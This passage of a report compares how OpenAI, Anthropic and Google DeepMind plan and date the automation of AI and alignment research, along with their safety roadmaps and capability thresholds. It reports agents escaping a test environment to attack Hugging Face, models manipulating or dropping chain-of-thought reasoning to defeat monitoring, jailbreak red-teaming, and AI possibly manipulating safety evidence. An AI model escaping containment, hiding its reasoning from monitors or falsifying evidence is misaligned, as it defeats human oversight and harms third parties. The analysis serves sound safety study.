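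Agents can need help and still count as interns, since human interns need plenty of it and OpenAI's definition includes human direction. Task length is a bigger problem. The definition mentions work that takes a few days, but the post's text gives no success rate for tasks that long. In November, OpenAI estimated that agents had succeeded at 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, a month after the deadline. Agents probably succeeded less often at tasks lasting several days, since more can go wrong in a longer task.

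So the claim is plausible if it means that OpenAI's agents sometimes complete multi-day tasks with a person guiding them, but the published figures do not show that they do so reliably. OpenAI called its measurements preliminary and warned that the pace of research would probably not keep up with these numbers, because the tasks that agents do badly will become the bottleneck.

### How outsiders received it

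Some OpenAI staff had made a similar claim before the post came out. Noam Brown, a senior researcher, told The Information in July that he would choose GPT-5.6, the company's latest announced model, over a human research intern for most tasks. Comparing the system with human interns is a more natural test than OpenAI's, since the system is named after them, but this is one employee's opinion of his own company's product.

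Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) complained that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, measured its own progress and then declared the goal met. The article also objected that most of the evidence was about spending. That is a little unfair to the data on task success, but OpenAI's own classifier produced those data, and OpenAI's post names no outside evaluator who checked them. OpenAI argues in the post that the law should require AI companies to track their progress toward recursive self-improvement in public, but public reporting alone would not ensure that anyone outside the company evaluates that progress.

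Other reactions concerned the 3.1 figure. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, cautioned that it could be misread as meaning that AI was adding the equivalent of three more researchers for each human one. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, wrote that OpenAI's agents produced more than three days of research output for every day its people worked, but OpenAI had measured the agents' running time, not their output.

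Willison (2026), writing on his weblog, thought that "RSI", for recursive self-improvement, had become OpenAI's "new AGI", and noted that the post didn't spell out the acronym. The complaint has some substance, because definitions of RSI vary widely. OpenAI had moved away from "AGI", which was also overloaded, in October 2025.

### Where alignment comes in

The September 2026 and March 2028 targets are for AI research in general. OpenAI's 2023 plan was to use an automated researcher to finish the alignment work by July 2027. The March 2028 target for the automated researcher is eight months after that deadline.

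OpenAI still gives alignment as one of its reasons for building an automated researcher. Altman and Pachocki wrote in June that alignment is a hard research problem, and that their staff will need AI systems to help test ideas, find mistakes and explore alternatives. They believe OpenAI cannot make enough progress otherwise. If they are right and the systems arrive late or turn out to be untrustworthy, OpenAI's only good fallback is to stop making its models more capable.

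OpenAI says that an automated researcher "can also be" an alignment researcher, but none of the figures in the text of its September post separates alignment research from other research. Readers therefore cannot tell whether even the intern is useful for alignment research.

Pachocki gave a reason for optimism in the spring interview. He thinks tasks that are hard to evaluate have a lot in common with tasks that take a long time. Someone with a year to solve a perfectly well-defined mathematical problem still faces an open-ended question on the first day. A system that can handle year-long projects must therefore have learned to judge partial progress without a clear score. Alignment researchers need that skill too, so a system that met the 2028 target might be better at alignment than today's coding agents would suggest.

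The comparison with a mathematician is limited because alignment researchers may have no equivalent of a finished proof. Other people can check the mathematician's proof at the end of the year, and developers can use that result to train the model's judgement about the earlier steps. Alignment researchers need to know whether a method will work on a much smarter system before anyone builds it.

A little evidence on this comes from inside OpenAI. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reported that in November, safety-monitoring researchers credited people with every idea they named for two recent models. Some researchers in pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, said they had developed ideas for the newer model in conversation with Codex. But post-training researchers also credited people with all their ideas,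 so this is not a clean split between safety and capabilities.

Supervision may also get harder before 2028. On the October livestream, Pachocki presented five layers of safety: value alignment, goal alignment, reliability, robustness against attack, and the safety of the wider system. Neither The Decoder's report nor Altman's recap gives a date for any of them. Pachocki also described a central new line of research on chains of thought, the reasoning models write out as they work. If developers leave part of that reasoning alone during training, it should remain a more accurate record of how the model thinks. In his recap, Altman called this tool "somewhat fragile".

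Less than a year later, OpenAI had kept its date for the researcher, but Pachocki wrote that the company's ability to rely on monitoring chains of thought, one of its main ways of supervising such a system, was "progressively diminishing". According to Kahn, advanced models such as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, can manipulate their written reasoning, and some can finish complex tasks without writing any.

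OpenAI writes in the September post that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), and that it cannot assume alignment will keep pace with capabilities. It adds that the benefits of automated research do not make rapid self-improvement a good idea. Pachocki nevertheless writes, in a passage of his essay reposted on OpenAI's community forum as *Jakub Pachocki, Chief Scientist at OpenAI*, that internal results lead him to strongly expect that progress could continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement. He calls for "extreme caution". OpenAI wrote in November that its reports did not signal "an intention to pursue full RSI", but it hasn't explained how much more autonomy a supervised automated researcher would need before that term applied.

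Pachocki's strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is "the need to build defensive systems". Kahn quotes this line and thinks Pachocki's position is circular, because it answers the dangers of powerful AI by building more powerful AI. It isn't circular if other developers are going to build dangerous systems anyway, since OpenAI would then need something to defend against them. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, and it would be much weaker if they all slowed down together. Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, and thinks no company can responsibly go on scaling at full speed for much longer.

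The post includes some data on the effects of a partial slowdown. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On July 20, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, and it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On August 7, after early signs that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, it restricted work on that model further. Over the next week, in the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop.

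Researchers had mostly found other uses for the chips, so a pause of this kind may delay the March 2028 target very little. It gives alignment researchers extra time only on the models it covers. OpenAI did not report how much of the freed computing power went to alignment.

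## Anthropic's dated safety goals and its undated plans for automated alignment research

Anthropic sets dates for smaller pieces of work than OpenAI, which has set them for very large goals such as solving superintelligence alignment or building an automated researcher. Anthropic's dated goals include a report on data retention and a better method for attacking its own safeguards. Most of Anthropic's goals are due within a year, and an outsider can usually work out what would count as finishing them.

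Anthropic has no date for automated alignment research, although it thinks AI systems might be able to do the work of whole research teams within months.

### Public goals that Anthropic can change

Anthropic publishes its Frontier Safety Roadmap to meet a requirement introduced in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026. The policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

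The roadmap goals are part of Anthropic's own plans, but Anthropic describes them as "not hard commitments but rather public goals" against which it will openly grade its progress. Anthropic can revise the goals at any time, and promises only to "strive to avoid" making one less ambitious just because the company failed to carry it out.

The dates are meant to serve as a "forcing function", a deadline that gets people to do work they would otherwise put off. Large safety projects need several departments to cooperate and can conflict with immediate commercial priorities. Anthropic believes earlier versions of the policy had this effect on its ASL-3 protections, a set of safeguards against misuse and theft of its models.

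The public roadmap omits some details to protect intellectual property and avoid helping attackers. The complete version is available to all full-time employees, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. Anthropic's staff would be best placed to notice if the company quietly dropped a goal.

Anthropic also stated how confident it was in most of the goals it set in February 2026 and has since archived. It was highly confident that it could write a report on time, but only moderately confident about a goal that depended on a research result (*Previous goals*, 2026). These labels are more informative than a date alone, but percentages would be better, because readers can't tell whether a company with "moderate confidence" in three goals should have met two of them or all three.

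In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI safety policy, called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He thinks the whole policy depends on trusting Anthropic, because Anthropic can change its contents and also decides whether its own safety arguments are strong enough. That's largely right, but the dated goals require less trust than the rest of the policy, because anyone can compare their archived wording with what Anthropic later reported.

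### What happened to the first goals

By early December 2026, Anthropic had completed or retired seven dated goals.

| Goal | Target date | Confidence when set | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on data retention | April 1, 2026 | High | Finished on March 29. Anthropic later decided against a follow-up goal. |
| Begin one to three ambitious "moonshot" security projects | April 1, 2026 | High | Anthropic recorded on April 2 that it had begun two. |
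| Publish policy proposals for governments | July 1, 2026 | None given | Anthropic decided on July 8 that a framework it had published in June met the goal. |
| Phase 1 of a highly secure research environment | May 15, 2026, moved to September 30 | None given | "Broadly achieved", according to Anthropic on October 19. |
| Build a prototype that verifies which model produced an output | September 30, 2026 | None given | "Broadly achieved", according to Anthropic on October 19. |
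| Uphold Claude's Constitution | October 1, 2026 | High for some parts, moderate for others | Retired on October 19. |
| Automate red-teaming | January 1, 2027 | Moderate | Completed on October 6. |

By its own account, Anthropic finished five of the seven goals on or close to the original date. Some of these were not very demanding, because a company can nearly always write a report or start a project if it wants to.

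The red-teaming goal was harder. Red-teaming means attacking your own system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic already paid outsiders through a bug bounty to look for jailbreaks, in this case inputs that get a model past the classifiers meant to stop it from helping someone make chemical or biological weapons. It wanted an internal method of finding them that would do at least as well as all the bounty participants combined.

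Anthropic built an automated system and compared its results with those of bounties the company had run from April 20 to September 11. The system and the human participants worked on the same eight questions against three generations of classifiers, which makes 24 combinations. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of them and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

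This result is impressive, but Anthropic compared its system with the best single submission in each combination, and hundreds of people working together might find a wider variety of jailbreaks than the best of them would alone. Anthropic says the system's findings were also more substantial in aggregate, which was the test it had set, but it made that judgement itself and had not yet published the detailed account it promised.

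The delayed security project aimed to find out what Anthropic's work would look like under extreme precautions, including networks cut off from the outside world. Phase 1 was an inventory of the necessary components, with a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. In May, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months so that staff could work on a long list of more ordinary security improvements, which it expected to do more good.

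When Anthropic announced the delay, it also said that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". One of the strongest protections it was considering might therefore not be ready before the systems it was meant to protect.

By October, Anthropic had produced the inventory and a prototype environment for measuring how much the precautions would reduce productivity. It had chosen to do other work instead of focusing on the matching physical security. "Broadly achieved" seems a fair description, since Phase 1 was only supposed to be a preliminary study.

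Whether Anthropic met its policy goal is more debatable. It had promised proposals for managing the industry's risks globally. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), which the company counts as meeting the goal, is mainly for the US federal government, although Anthropic thinks many of the principles apply elsewhere.

### The alignment goal that Anthropic retired

Only one of the roadmap's dated goals came under the heading of alignment. Claude's Constitution is a document in which Anthropic describes the kind of entity it wants Claude to be and the principles it hopes Claude will follow. The goal, due on October 1, 2026, was to check more systematically that Anthropic's training matched this document and that Claude's behaviour did too. It had several parts:

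- Keep the public Constitution in step with the version used in training.
- Run an oversight process over a representative sample of the data and rewards used in later training, looking for serious conflicts with the Constitution.
- Assess Claude's behaviour with both interpretability and other methods, and publish the findings.
- Thoroughly red-team the arguments for thinking Claude is aligned, probably by checking whether the assessment catches models that researchers have deliberately misaligned.

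Anthropic changed the first part in July. It had planned to update the public document within 90 days of a relevant internal change. Under the new wording, the 90 days start when it deploys a model trained on the changed version. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the change also gives the company more time, since it has to train a model before deploying it.

On October 19, eighteen days after the deadline, Anthropic reported that it had kept the Constitution public and up to date. It also said that agreement with the Constitution was now a core measure in its automated alignment assessment, and that it reported the results for every model it assessed. It said it had included evidence from interpretability in all its recent system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models.

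Two parts had gone less well. Anthropic had tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models, but "not as extensively as we had intended". It had also run the oversight process on its training data, but stopped running it routinely because it found nothing that existing reviews weren't catching. A later run on another sample found nothing either.

The search found nothing, which may mean that the training data contains no serious conflicts with the Constitution. But the goal covered only conflicts that Claude could detect, so the search could have missed a subtle problem or one that Claude shares. Dropping a check that duplicates other checks is a reasonable use of staff time. The result would be more reassuring if Anthropic had planted some bad examples in the data and shown that the process could find them. Its update does not describe such a test.

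Anthropic then retired the goal while it spends "more time reflecting on which goals are most effective for alignment". It did not say whether it had met the goal, although it did say this about its security projects the same day. Under the original wording, Anthropic probably met the goal only in part. In February, it had written that it would need to do more than its existing limited exercises before it could claim to have thoroughly red-teamed its arguments, and in October it admitted it had done less than it had planned.

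This also tests Anthropic's promise to avoid weakening goals merely because it failed to carry them out. Anthropic says it wants better goals, which is a reason the policy allows. A company that had run out of time could give the same reason, and outsiders cannot tell the difference until they see the replacement.

There was no replacement as of late November. The alignment section of the roadmap contained only the retirement notice, a promise to publish more about Anthropic's thinking, and the rule about updating the Constitution within 90 days.

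### The 2027 interpretability goal

Anthropic set another alignment goal with a date before it published the roadmap. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, chief executive Dario Amodei argued that developers need to understand how their models work internally before those models become extremely powerful. He wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

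That would help a great deal with automated alignment research. If people could look inside an AI that does research and find most of what was wrong with it, they could rely less on its behavior and the quality of its arguments.

In the same essay, Amodei bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. That is a somewhat higher standard than the 2027 goal, but the gap of at least three years still suggests that 2027 was an ambitious target rather than his best guess about when the field would mature.

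Anthropic did not carry the 2027 goal over into the roadmap. The retired alignment goal was much weaker, requiring only that interpretability add "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". A method that catches one problem in twenty would meet it if other methods missed that problem. Anthropic was only moderately confident of meeting even this goal, and warned that applying interpretability to a new frontier model might take longer than the time available before release.

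Anthropic's October update shows progress, because interpretability is now a regular part of its assessments. But regular use doesn't show that the method catches most problems. To show that, Anthropic would need something like a large set of models with known but hidden faults and a count of how many its researchers found. It gives no such count in the roadmap or its archive, and doesn't mention the 2027 goal in either. Amodei's "by 2027" could mean before the year begins, which leaves less than a month, or during the year.

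### The goals still open

Five dated goals remained on the roadmap after the October revision:

- **December 15, 2026:** a policy proposal on how governments can support independent evaluators who work inside AI companies.
- **January 1, 2027:** a system that investigates attempts to misuse Claude, starting with possible cyberattacks, with little or no human involvement.
- **January 1, 2027:** progress toward an "eyes on everything" state, in which Anthropic keeps central records of all its critical AI development and uses AI to search them for signs of theft, sabotage or other worrying behaviour by people or AI systems.
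- **January 15, 2027:** a policy framework for controlling the pace of AI development, or an explanation of why Anthropic decided not to publish one.
- **July 1, 2027:** a strong majority of the items on its list of security improvements. In October, Anthropic added physical security at data centres to this goal.

Anthropic does not appear to have published the December 15 proposal yet, but it has done some of the groundwork. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, was starting to receive access similar to an employee's. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

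*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation on frontier AI. Anthropic is not known to have claimed that this essay meets the goal, and an outline of principles would barely meet it. The promised proposal is supposed to cover who pays the evaluators, what access they need and how to protect their independence.

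The essay also overlaps with the January 15 goal, since Amodei proposes a legal limit on how quickly companies can use new models to build the next generation. Anthropic can meet that goal either by publishing something or by explaining why it hasn't, so it can hardly miss the goal unless it stays silent.

### A forecast for early 2027 without a matching goal

The roadmap includes Anthropic's forecast that, "as soon as early 2027", its AI systems could plausibly fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier teams of human researchers in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Its examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself.

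The forecast is cautious because Anthropic says only that such a capability is plausible, and dramatic acceleration would fulfill it even if people still did much of the work. But Anthropic made the forecast in February 2026, about a year before early 2027, and had not softened or moved it by late November, when the date was only weeks or months away.

Anthropic expects to have accomplished most of its goals by that point. It lists the moonshot security projects, the red-teaming and attack investigations, the policy roadmap, "eyes on everything" and consistent alignment audits. In November the list still included the alignment audits, although Anthropic had retired the goal that covered them. The general security improvements are not on the list, and their deadline of July 1, 2027 could fall months after the capability arrives.

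The scaling policy contains a more exact version of the same capability, as a threshold for stronger protections. In version 3.0, the working test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced this in April with two conditions, either of which is enough:

1. Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than about five times the cost.
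2. AI capabilities are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at twice the rate they would without significant help from AI, and it is plausible that automation is largely responsible.

Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding condition because growth in AI compounds. In Anthropic's example, a normal year triples both compute and algorithmic efficiency, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which gives an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) rather than an 18-fold gain. Anthropic also notes that making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily double progress.

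The first condition presumably includes the scientists and engineers who work on alignment. If so, Anthropic has already described the point at which AI could do all of its alignment research. But it treats that point as a danger threshold, and it plans to respond with the familiar security projects, monitoring, alignment assessments, red-teaming and published risk reports. Anthropic doesn't say in that plan that the AI systems would then start working on alignment.

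Where the policy does discuss AI doing safety work, in its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic warns that by this stage AI systems might do much of the research behind a developer's risk assessments and might also be good at deception. It says developers should then consider the possibility that AI has manipulated much of their key evidence. Such manipulation would be deliberate, unlike the honest mistakes that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

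Mowshowitz objected that none of the planned responses deals with the main danger of automated AI research, a sudden and very rapid improvement in capabilities. He agreed that the safeguards are good and necessary, but thought they prevented only some secondary problems. Anthropic now seems to accept part of this objection. When it added the January 15 goal, it wrote that speed itself could become an important risk, because automation might advance AI faster than safety measures can keep up.

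Anthropic has set dates for automating other kinds of safety work. The finished red-teaming system took over a job that people used to do, and the two goals due on January 1 also depend on AI doing work that would otherwise need a large human staff. But people can check the results of this work. They can test whether a jailbreak gets past the classifier, and investigators can compare an AI's conclusions about an attack with their own. Alignment researchers often have no such check, so it would be harder to define "automated" for their work and to know when Anthropic had achieved it.

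Anthropic has not explained why it sets no date for automated alignment research. One possible reason is that it uses dates to coordinate departments, and its alignment researchers, who already run experiments in which Claude does alignment work, may not need that pressure. Anthropic gave a similar reason in May for not setting another data retention goal, saying that its internal processes would provide enough pressure. It may also think that nobody can predict the date, although it did set one for red-teaming, which it called a research problem with progress that "may be hard to predict".

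The unredacted roadmap could conceivably contain a date that the public version leaves out. That seems unlikely, because a target for automated alignment research would reveal little to an attacker.

### Plans ordered by capability

In September 2024, Sam Bowman, who leads a technical safety research group at Anthropic, published *The Checklist*, an essay on what a company like Anthropic would have to do for the development of broadly superhuman AI to go well. He presented it as his own view, though he drew heavily on discussions with colleagues, and it isn't company policy. The essay places automated safety research in a sequence.

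Bowman divided the work into three periods according to how the best models compare with transformative AI, meaning AI that could replace people in any job they can do remotely, including AI research. In the first period, models fall short of this, and developers do most of the preparation. They have to learn, among other things, how to align early transformative AI well enough to get useful work out of it safely.

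He called the second period "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework". In this period, the best models are starting to count as transformative but are not yet far better than people at most things, and people can still roughly follow what the models are doing. AI speeds up research on both capabilities and safety. By the third period, when models are broadly superhuman, developers should have finished most of their technical safety work.

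Bowman assumed that transformative AI would probably arrive this decade if it was possible at all, but he set no dates for the periods in his plan. Automated alignment research begins whenever models are able to do it, so the plan still makes sense if AI progress is faster or slower than expected. Leike had to allow for this separately in his four-year plan.

The drawback is that nobody knows how long the second period will last. Bowman expected it to arrive gradually and somewhat ambiguously, and warned that it could end abruptly if advances in AI research began to speed up further advances. A developer might not be sure the period had begun until much of it was over. A plan that orders the stages correctly can still leave too little time in the second, when AI is supposed to do much of the safety research.

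Amodei announced two measures on November 30 that go some way toward creating that time. Anthropic has delayed pretraining of its next model from November until January 2027 to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), it will wait longer if the improvements are not good enough by January. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others.

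The second measure is a trial rule for models that advance the frontier. For 14 days after Anthropic finishes training such a model, it will not use the model for research meant to make the next generation more capable. It may use the model for security and safety research during that time if it has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally. This is the closest Anthropic comes to a schedule for automated safety research, but the 14 days start when training ends rather than on a calendar date, and Amodei's main aim is to give human researchers time to study the new model.

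Anthropic has adopted a two-week wait, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei recommends. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days after a large jump in capability, with regulators able to extend the wait. Some politicians want to go much further. Representative Greg Casar told his followers that AI too powerful for humans to control should be banned outright, as reported in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

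As announced, the rule also doesn't cover older models, so Anthropic could use its previous model for capabilities research throughout the 14 days. And before the new model can start on safety research, people have to decide that it is safe enough to trust with the work. If that assessment takes ten days, safety research gets a four-day head start.

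## Why Google DeepMind's safety plan sets no dates

Google DeepMind released its safety plan in April 2025. Shah and colleagues, who wrote the plan, did not know when very capable AI would arrive but thought it might be soon. They therefore aimed for an "anytime" approach, which a developer can put in place quickly whenever it is needed.

This restricts the safety measures Google DeepMind considers. The company favours measures that developers can add to the way they already train and run models. It leaves out agent foundations (the theoretical study of goal-directed systems) and formal methods because such work could take many years, but still thinks this work deserves investment, since it could make AI safer in the long run. It describes the faster, more experimental methods as "ready sooner, but with rough edges".

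Monitoring is an example of an anytime measure because the developer can add it to a model that already exists. The developer treats the model like an employee who might be working against the company. A fast system checks everything the model does and passes the most suspicious cases to a slower, more capable one.

A plan can be urgent without setting dates. Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) summarized the plan's argument as a warning that developers can't put off working out how to control AGI. Shah and colleagues compare the situation to the Manhattan Project, where scientists could not simply test whether a nuclear weapon would ignite the atmosphere and had to rule this out by theoretical analysis.

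### The assumptions about timing

The plan rests on five assumptions about how AI will develop. One is that developers will keep building AI roughly as they do now, by training models with increasing computing power, more data and better algorithms. If they don't, measures designed for today's models might not fit the dangerous ones.

Shah and colleagues defend this assumption mainly for the years to 2030. The computing power used in the largest training runs had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, faster than mobile phone adoption, which only doubled each year at its peak. They cite Sevilla and colleagues, who found that there would probably be enough electricity, chips and data in 2030 for a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. They also know of no rival approach that is close to ready, and they say companies have invested too much in the current one to switch easily.

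If AI progress stalls, much of Google DeepMind's safety research will matter less, but the danger will also be smaller. If a different kind of AI replaces today's, the company will have to rethink the plan from the beginning.

Shah and colleagues also assume that AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level. AI has already passed the best people at chess, Go and predicting the structure of proteins. The top chess program's rating in 2024 gave it an expected win rate of 98.8% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. They found no principled reason why more general systems would stop at the level of the most capable humans. So developers can't count on a long pause at AGI to finish their safety research.

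Google DeepMind finds it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030, but gives no probability. Forecasts vary widely and change quickly. When Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2022, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In their 2023 survey, the date was 2047. A company that had based its deadlines on the first survey would have had to move them thirteen years earlier.

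Older forecasts also give little reason to trust a single date. In 1960 the Nobel laureate Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predictions about AI and could not distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, makes public forecasts about AGI, but Shah and colleagues do not base the plan on any one forecast.

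Google DeepMind next assumes that AI research might accelerate itself. Better AI can do more research, but each further improvement may be harder to find. Erdil and colleagues, whose work Google DeepMind cites, express the balance between these effects as a ratio, r = λ/β, where λ measures how much progress responds to extra research effort and β measures how quickly new improvements become harder to find.

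If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, progress keeps accelerating when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. With r at 0.83, for example, doubling the research effort makes the software only about 1.8 times as efficient, which isn't enough to keep progress accelerating.

The 0.83 estimate is for computer chess, which has the best data, but its standard error of 0.15 means the true value could be above 1. In several other fields, the median estimate is above 1, though the difference is not statistically significant. The model is also very simple. It leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which makes it overestimate the speed of progress, and it assumes that nobody buys more chips, which makes it underestimate that speed. Shah and colleagues conclude only that runaway progress is plausible enough to plan for.

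Finally, Google DeepMind assumes that progress is roughly continuous, meaning that general ability rises fairly smoothly as developers put in more computing power, data and research effort. Dangerous abilities should therefore not catch developers by surprise. This assumption does the most to make dates unnecessary, because the company can monitor what models can do instead of following a schedule. It also lets the company postpone some problems, including the new risks that superintelligence would bring.

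The evidence for continuity is fairly good for broad measures of ability. Individual tasks are less predictable, but Shah and colleagues found only a few where a model jumped from guessing to more than 90% accuracy. In both examples they describe, the jump came with roughly ten times as much training compute or more. They worry, however, that someone outside the company could discover a technique that suddenly makes an already released model much more capable.

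A bigger difficulty is that Shah and colleagues assume progress will be smooth relative to research effort, not time. If AI systems did ten years' worth of research in one year, abilities that would have emerged over a decade could appear within months of each other. Human researchers would experience that as a jump. Shah and colleagues answer that AI would speed up safety research too, so the plan depends heavily on AI being good at it by then.

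### What AI would do in the safety work

Shah and colleagues believe that AI will ultimately have to do "the vast majority of the cognitive labor relevant to AI safety". They agree that developers should automate alignment research when feasible, but treat this as a way to speed up the work "rather than as the primary aim". OpenAI, by contrast, organised its 2023 plan around building an automated alignment researcher.

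AI has a more central role in Google DeepMind's plans for oversight, as it did in Leike's. In one method, two copies of a model each try to show a human judge the flaws in the other's answers. The aim is to give the model feedback as good as a person could give if they had unlimited time and fully understood why the model gave its answer.

Google DeepMind expects AI to take over parts of research first, such as writing code for experiments and creating datasets. Safety and capabilities researchers both do these tasks, so the company expects both kinds of research to speed up at similar rates in the near future. It doesn't know whether this will last. If AI ends up helping capabilities research much more, the company writes, developers may need to invest more in applying AI to safety. It leaves how to do that to future work, because the answer depends on what future systems are good at.

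Google DeepMind expects that automated researchers may have made human ones obsolete before superintelligence arrives. Each generation of AI would then have to align the next, much as Bowkis and colleagues describe. An aligned model would try its best at this. Tight monitoring might prevent a misaligned model from causing a disaster, but the model could still do poor or dishonest research that people would struggle to check. Monitoring, the plan's best example of a measure that works at short notice, therefore can't replace alignment when AI does the alignment research.

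Shah and colleagues attach no date, staffing figure or amount of computing power to Google DeepMind's safety plan. In 2023, by contrast, OpenAI promised a share of its computing power to alignment research.

### Capability thresholds in place of dates

Google's triggers are in a separate document that applies across the company. In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of which came out in April, the main thresholds are "Critical Capability Levels", points at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm without extra protection. Two of them concern machine learning research:

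- **Acceleration:** Google has used the model to speed up AI development, and AI progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate.
- **Automation:** the model can fully automate the work of any team at Google that is trying to improve AI capabilities, at about the same total cost.

The acceleration threshold shows how a trigger works:

1. Before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, Google tests how close the model is to the threshold. It can also look at how much AI has sped up its own research.
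2. Google sets an alert threshold slightly below the real one. If a model crosses it, Google analyses the risk and prepares a response plan. If the model still seems far from the real threshold and the risk is acceptable, Google may simply move the alert.
3. If the model reaches the real threshold, Google develops safeguards, which may include monitoring, limits on what the model can do, and alignment training. It tests them and writes a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.
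4. Google also protects the model's weights to a recommended security level, or decides that its existing security is adequate.
5. An internal governance body has to accept the remaining risk before Google releases the model or uses it for high-risk work inside the company, such as automating AI research.

The rule about internal use matters because a model could accelerate AI research without being released to the public. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced that Google would extend its safety case reviews to large internal deployments for this reason.

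But Google can keep developing a model that reaches the threshold if its security is adequate. The safeguards in step 3 are required only for release and high-risk internal use. Google also doesn't commit to using the model for alignment research. Like Anthropic's research threshold, this one determines when Google must add protection, not when automated alignment research should begin.

The acceleration threshold is also rather loosely worded. Google doesn't say how large an increase counts as "substantially", whereas Anthropic uses a doubling. By definition, a model reaches the threshold only after progress has already sped up. The alert threshold is supposed to provide earlier warning, but how much earlier depends on where Google sets it.

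Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though AI was automating some components of the work with people still involved. If that is right, Google has probably not reached the acceleration threshold yet. Mowshowitz, who reviewed the documents in *Gemini 4 Argon*, wrote that Google's summary of its frontier safety tests "cannot rule out various thresholds", though he was not referring specifically to AI research. A company that can't rule out that its model has reached a threshold has to decide whether to act as though it has.

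Google does set a schedule for implementing and reviewing the framework itself. When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced the first version, it aimed to implement it fully by early 2025. Google now promises to review the framework at least once a year.

### The midgame

Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team was "now fully in the midgame" and concentrating more on getting its methods into the systems Google uses. They still recommended the 2025 paper as the best account of their overall approach.

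The team used to prefer conceptual work that might apply to superintelligence. It avoided the everyday problems of Gemini, Google's main family of models, because they took a lot of effort and seemed to reveal little about future risks. It has since created an area called Deep Alignment, whose researchers work closely with the Gemini teams.

Shah and Farquhar now think progress on aligning today's models will probably carry over to the models that substantially accelerate AI research, because the two are similar enough. They also want to be ready if near-future Gemini models drive AI research. This change makes the plan more "anytime" in practice, since the team is now installing some of the measures it had wanted to be able to install quickly.

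One of the team's priorities is monitoring models' chains of thought. A model can hide its thinking on an easy task, but Shah and Farquhar argue that it needs written reasoning to complete a hard one. Mowshowitz similarly reports that Argon can often defeat such monitoring when it has a reason to, but then does worse on hard problems. If developers lose the ability to read this reasoning, Shah and Farquhar expect to rely next on other ways of controlling a model that might be misaligned, so this part of their plan also depends on a condition rather than a date.

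Shah and Farquhar's summary, which came fifteen months after the original paper, contains no dated goal for automated alignment research. The team has automated some smaller jobs. It has built agents that compare two versions of a model and quickly show researchers how a safety technique changed its behaviour. Several Deep Alignment projects have used these agents. Another system, Gram, tests models for a tendency to sabotage work and tries to find the cause. Shah and Farquhar don't present these tools as steps towards an automated researcher, and they don't say what would mark the end of the midgame.

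### The case for and against leaving out dates

Shah and colleagues argue for an undated plan because "timelines may be very short", so a developer must be able to act quickly. A schedule that ends in 2030 is not much use if dangerous systems arrive in 2027. Shah and Farquhar credit the Frontier Safety Framework with getting Google to start work on protections "well in advance of when they would be needed". Their example is probes, which look for signs of misuse in a model's internal activity and took a lot of preparation because they affect many parts of Google's infrastructure. This is the team's assessment of its own company, and it concerns misuse rather than alignment research, but it suggests that capability thresholds can get people to prepare early.

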